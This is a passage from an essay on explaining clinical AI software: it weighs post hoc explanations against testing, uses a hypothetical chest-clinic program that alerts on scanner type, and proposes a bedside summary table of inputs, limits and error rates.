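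The red sports car example supports the same point. Understanding a program doesn't always increase trust in it, but here people would be right to trust the program less, and they would know that only because they understood it. Outcome figures might never reveal the rule, since hospitals don't usually record what their patients drive. Program A has a similar flaw, which its perfect record at the chest clinic conceals.

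The comparison with an appeal court works for a decision that has already been made and that others can assess on its merits, as when a doctor reviews an alert by examining the patient. But a clinic also has to know when the program will next fail, whereas an appeal court doesn't have to predict the judge's next ruling. Courts also sometimes look beyond the written reasons, and may set aside even a well-reasoned ruling if the judge had a financial interest in the case.

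Knowing how reliable a program is also gives a doctor only limited help when the two disagree. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80% of the time on the same yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. They disagree with the program right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, and with the doctor right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The program is therefore right in about 69% of disagreements (18/26), and a doctor who knew nothing else should usually defer to it. But the 69% is an average over all disagreements, including those in which the doctor has good reason to think that the program cannot detect the problem. For example, a doctor who knew that program A needs a portable scan to raise an alert could disregard the lack of an alert for a patient with a fixed scan.

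### In defence of approximate explanations

Babic and Cohen have called post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they approximate a program without revealing how it works. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such explanations don't replicate a program's reasoning, but argue that they can still improve accuracy, help users predict the program's behaviour, and give clinicians evidence to justify their decisions, especially together with information about who built the program and how well it performs.

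Hatherley and colleagues rely on Senoner and colleagues' experiment with radiologists as evidence that explanations improve accuracy. The gain of 4.7 points is good evidence that heatmaps can help. They also cite the experiment to show that explanations help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, quoting its conclusion that experts with heatmaps overruled more wrong predictions. However, the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions than those without.

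Their argument about prediction is stronger. They cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its outputs. A doctor who can do this knows something true and useful about the program, even without knowing its internal steps. LIME could give the chest clinic's doctors this knowledge, because its weights for program A correctly imply that the alert will disappear without the portable scan. The vendor's sentence about oxygen leads to the wrong prediction. So the defence applies to approximate explanations that are right about the program's outputs in the cases that matter, and somebody has to test whether they are.

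Hatherley and colleagues also object to holding software to a higher standard than doctors. Doctors' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, and human explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet people still rely on them.

People can be wrong about why they made a choice, as the experiments with stockings and swapped faces showed. But a hospital judges whether a doctor is safe to practise by her training, her record and the scrutiny of colleagues, not by her account of her own thinking. When she says that a patient needs attention because his oxygen is low, her colleagues can check the oxygen, and her statement is a good justification whether or not the low oxygen was what first made her notice him. By the same standard, a vendor could present low oxygen as a reason to see the patient, but not as the cause of program A's alert.

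There are also reasons to ask more of software than of doctors. Every hospital that installs a faulty program gets the same fault, while one doctor's odd habit affects only that doctor's patients. A vendor can also rerun program A with one fact changed and everything else held fixed, which nobody can do with a doctor's judgement. This takes seconds, so a vendor has little excuse for not doing it.

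### What to have at the bedside

A clinician can use most software safely without knowing its mechanism, provided that what she has been told about it is true and that somebody else has done the checking. The information she needs is short. For program A, it might look like this:

| At the bedside | For program A | What somebody must have verified beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Scanner type and oxygen saturation only | That nothing else affects the result, by tracing the program |
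| What would change this result | With a fixed scan there would be no alert; with normal oxygen there still would be | Reruns of the current version with one input changed |
| Known limits | Never alerts for a patient with a fixed scan, however low the oxygen | Tests on patients who break the usual pattern |
| Reliability | Error rates at this hospital, for alerts and for missed patients | A local trial or audit, repeated after updates |

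A clinician who read this would know how to interpret a missing alert. Anyone who filled in the table before the clinic bought the program would probably have advised against buying it. It is better to find the problem then, because the experiments suggest that busy clinicians can't be relied on to spot a biased program from its explanations.

The second row is the most useful in a disagreement. It directs the clinician to a fact she can check, such as which scanner took the picture, and gives her something true to tell the patient. For an opaque image program, the vendor may be able to supply only the inputs, limits and error rates. The vendor should then leave the second row blank rather than fill it with an untested rationale.

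How software presents its output also affects clinicians' decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased program led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the program flagged a feature of the case without recommending what to do, their decisions remained unbiased. Program A could likewise display "portable scan, saturation 89%" and leave staff to judge the urgency.

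Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians wait, or record their own judgement, before they see the program's advice. This may reduce automation bias, but Chanda and colleagues' physicians recorded their own answers first and still gave up correct ones when a citation seemed to support the program. A hospital that uses such software should therefore track how often its clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one, as well as how often they are right overall.
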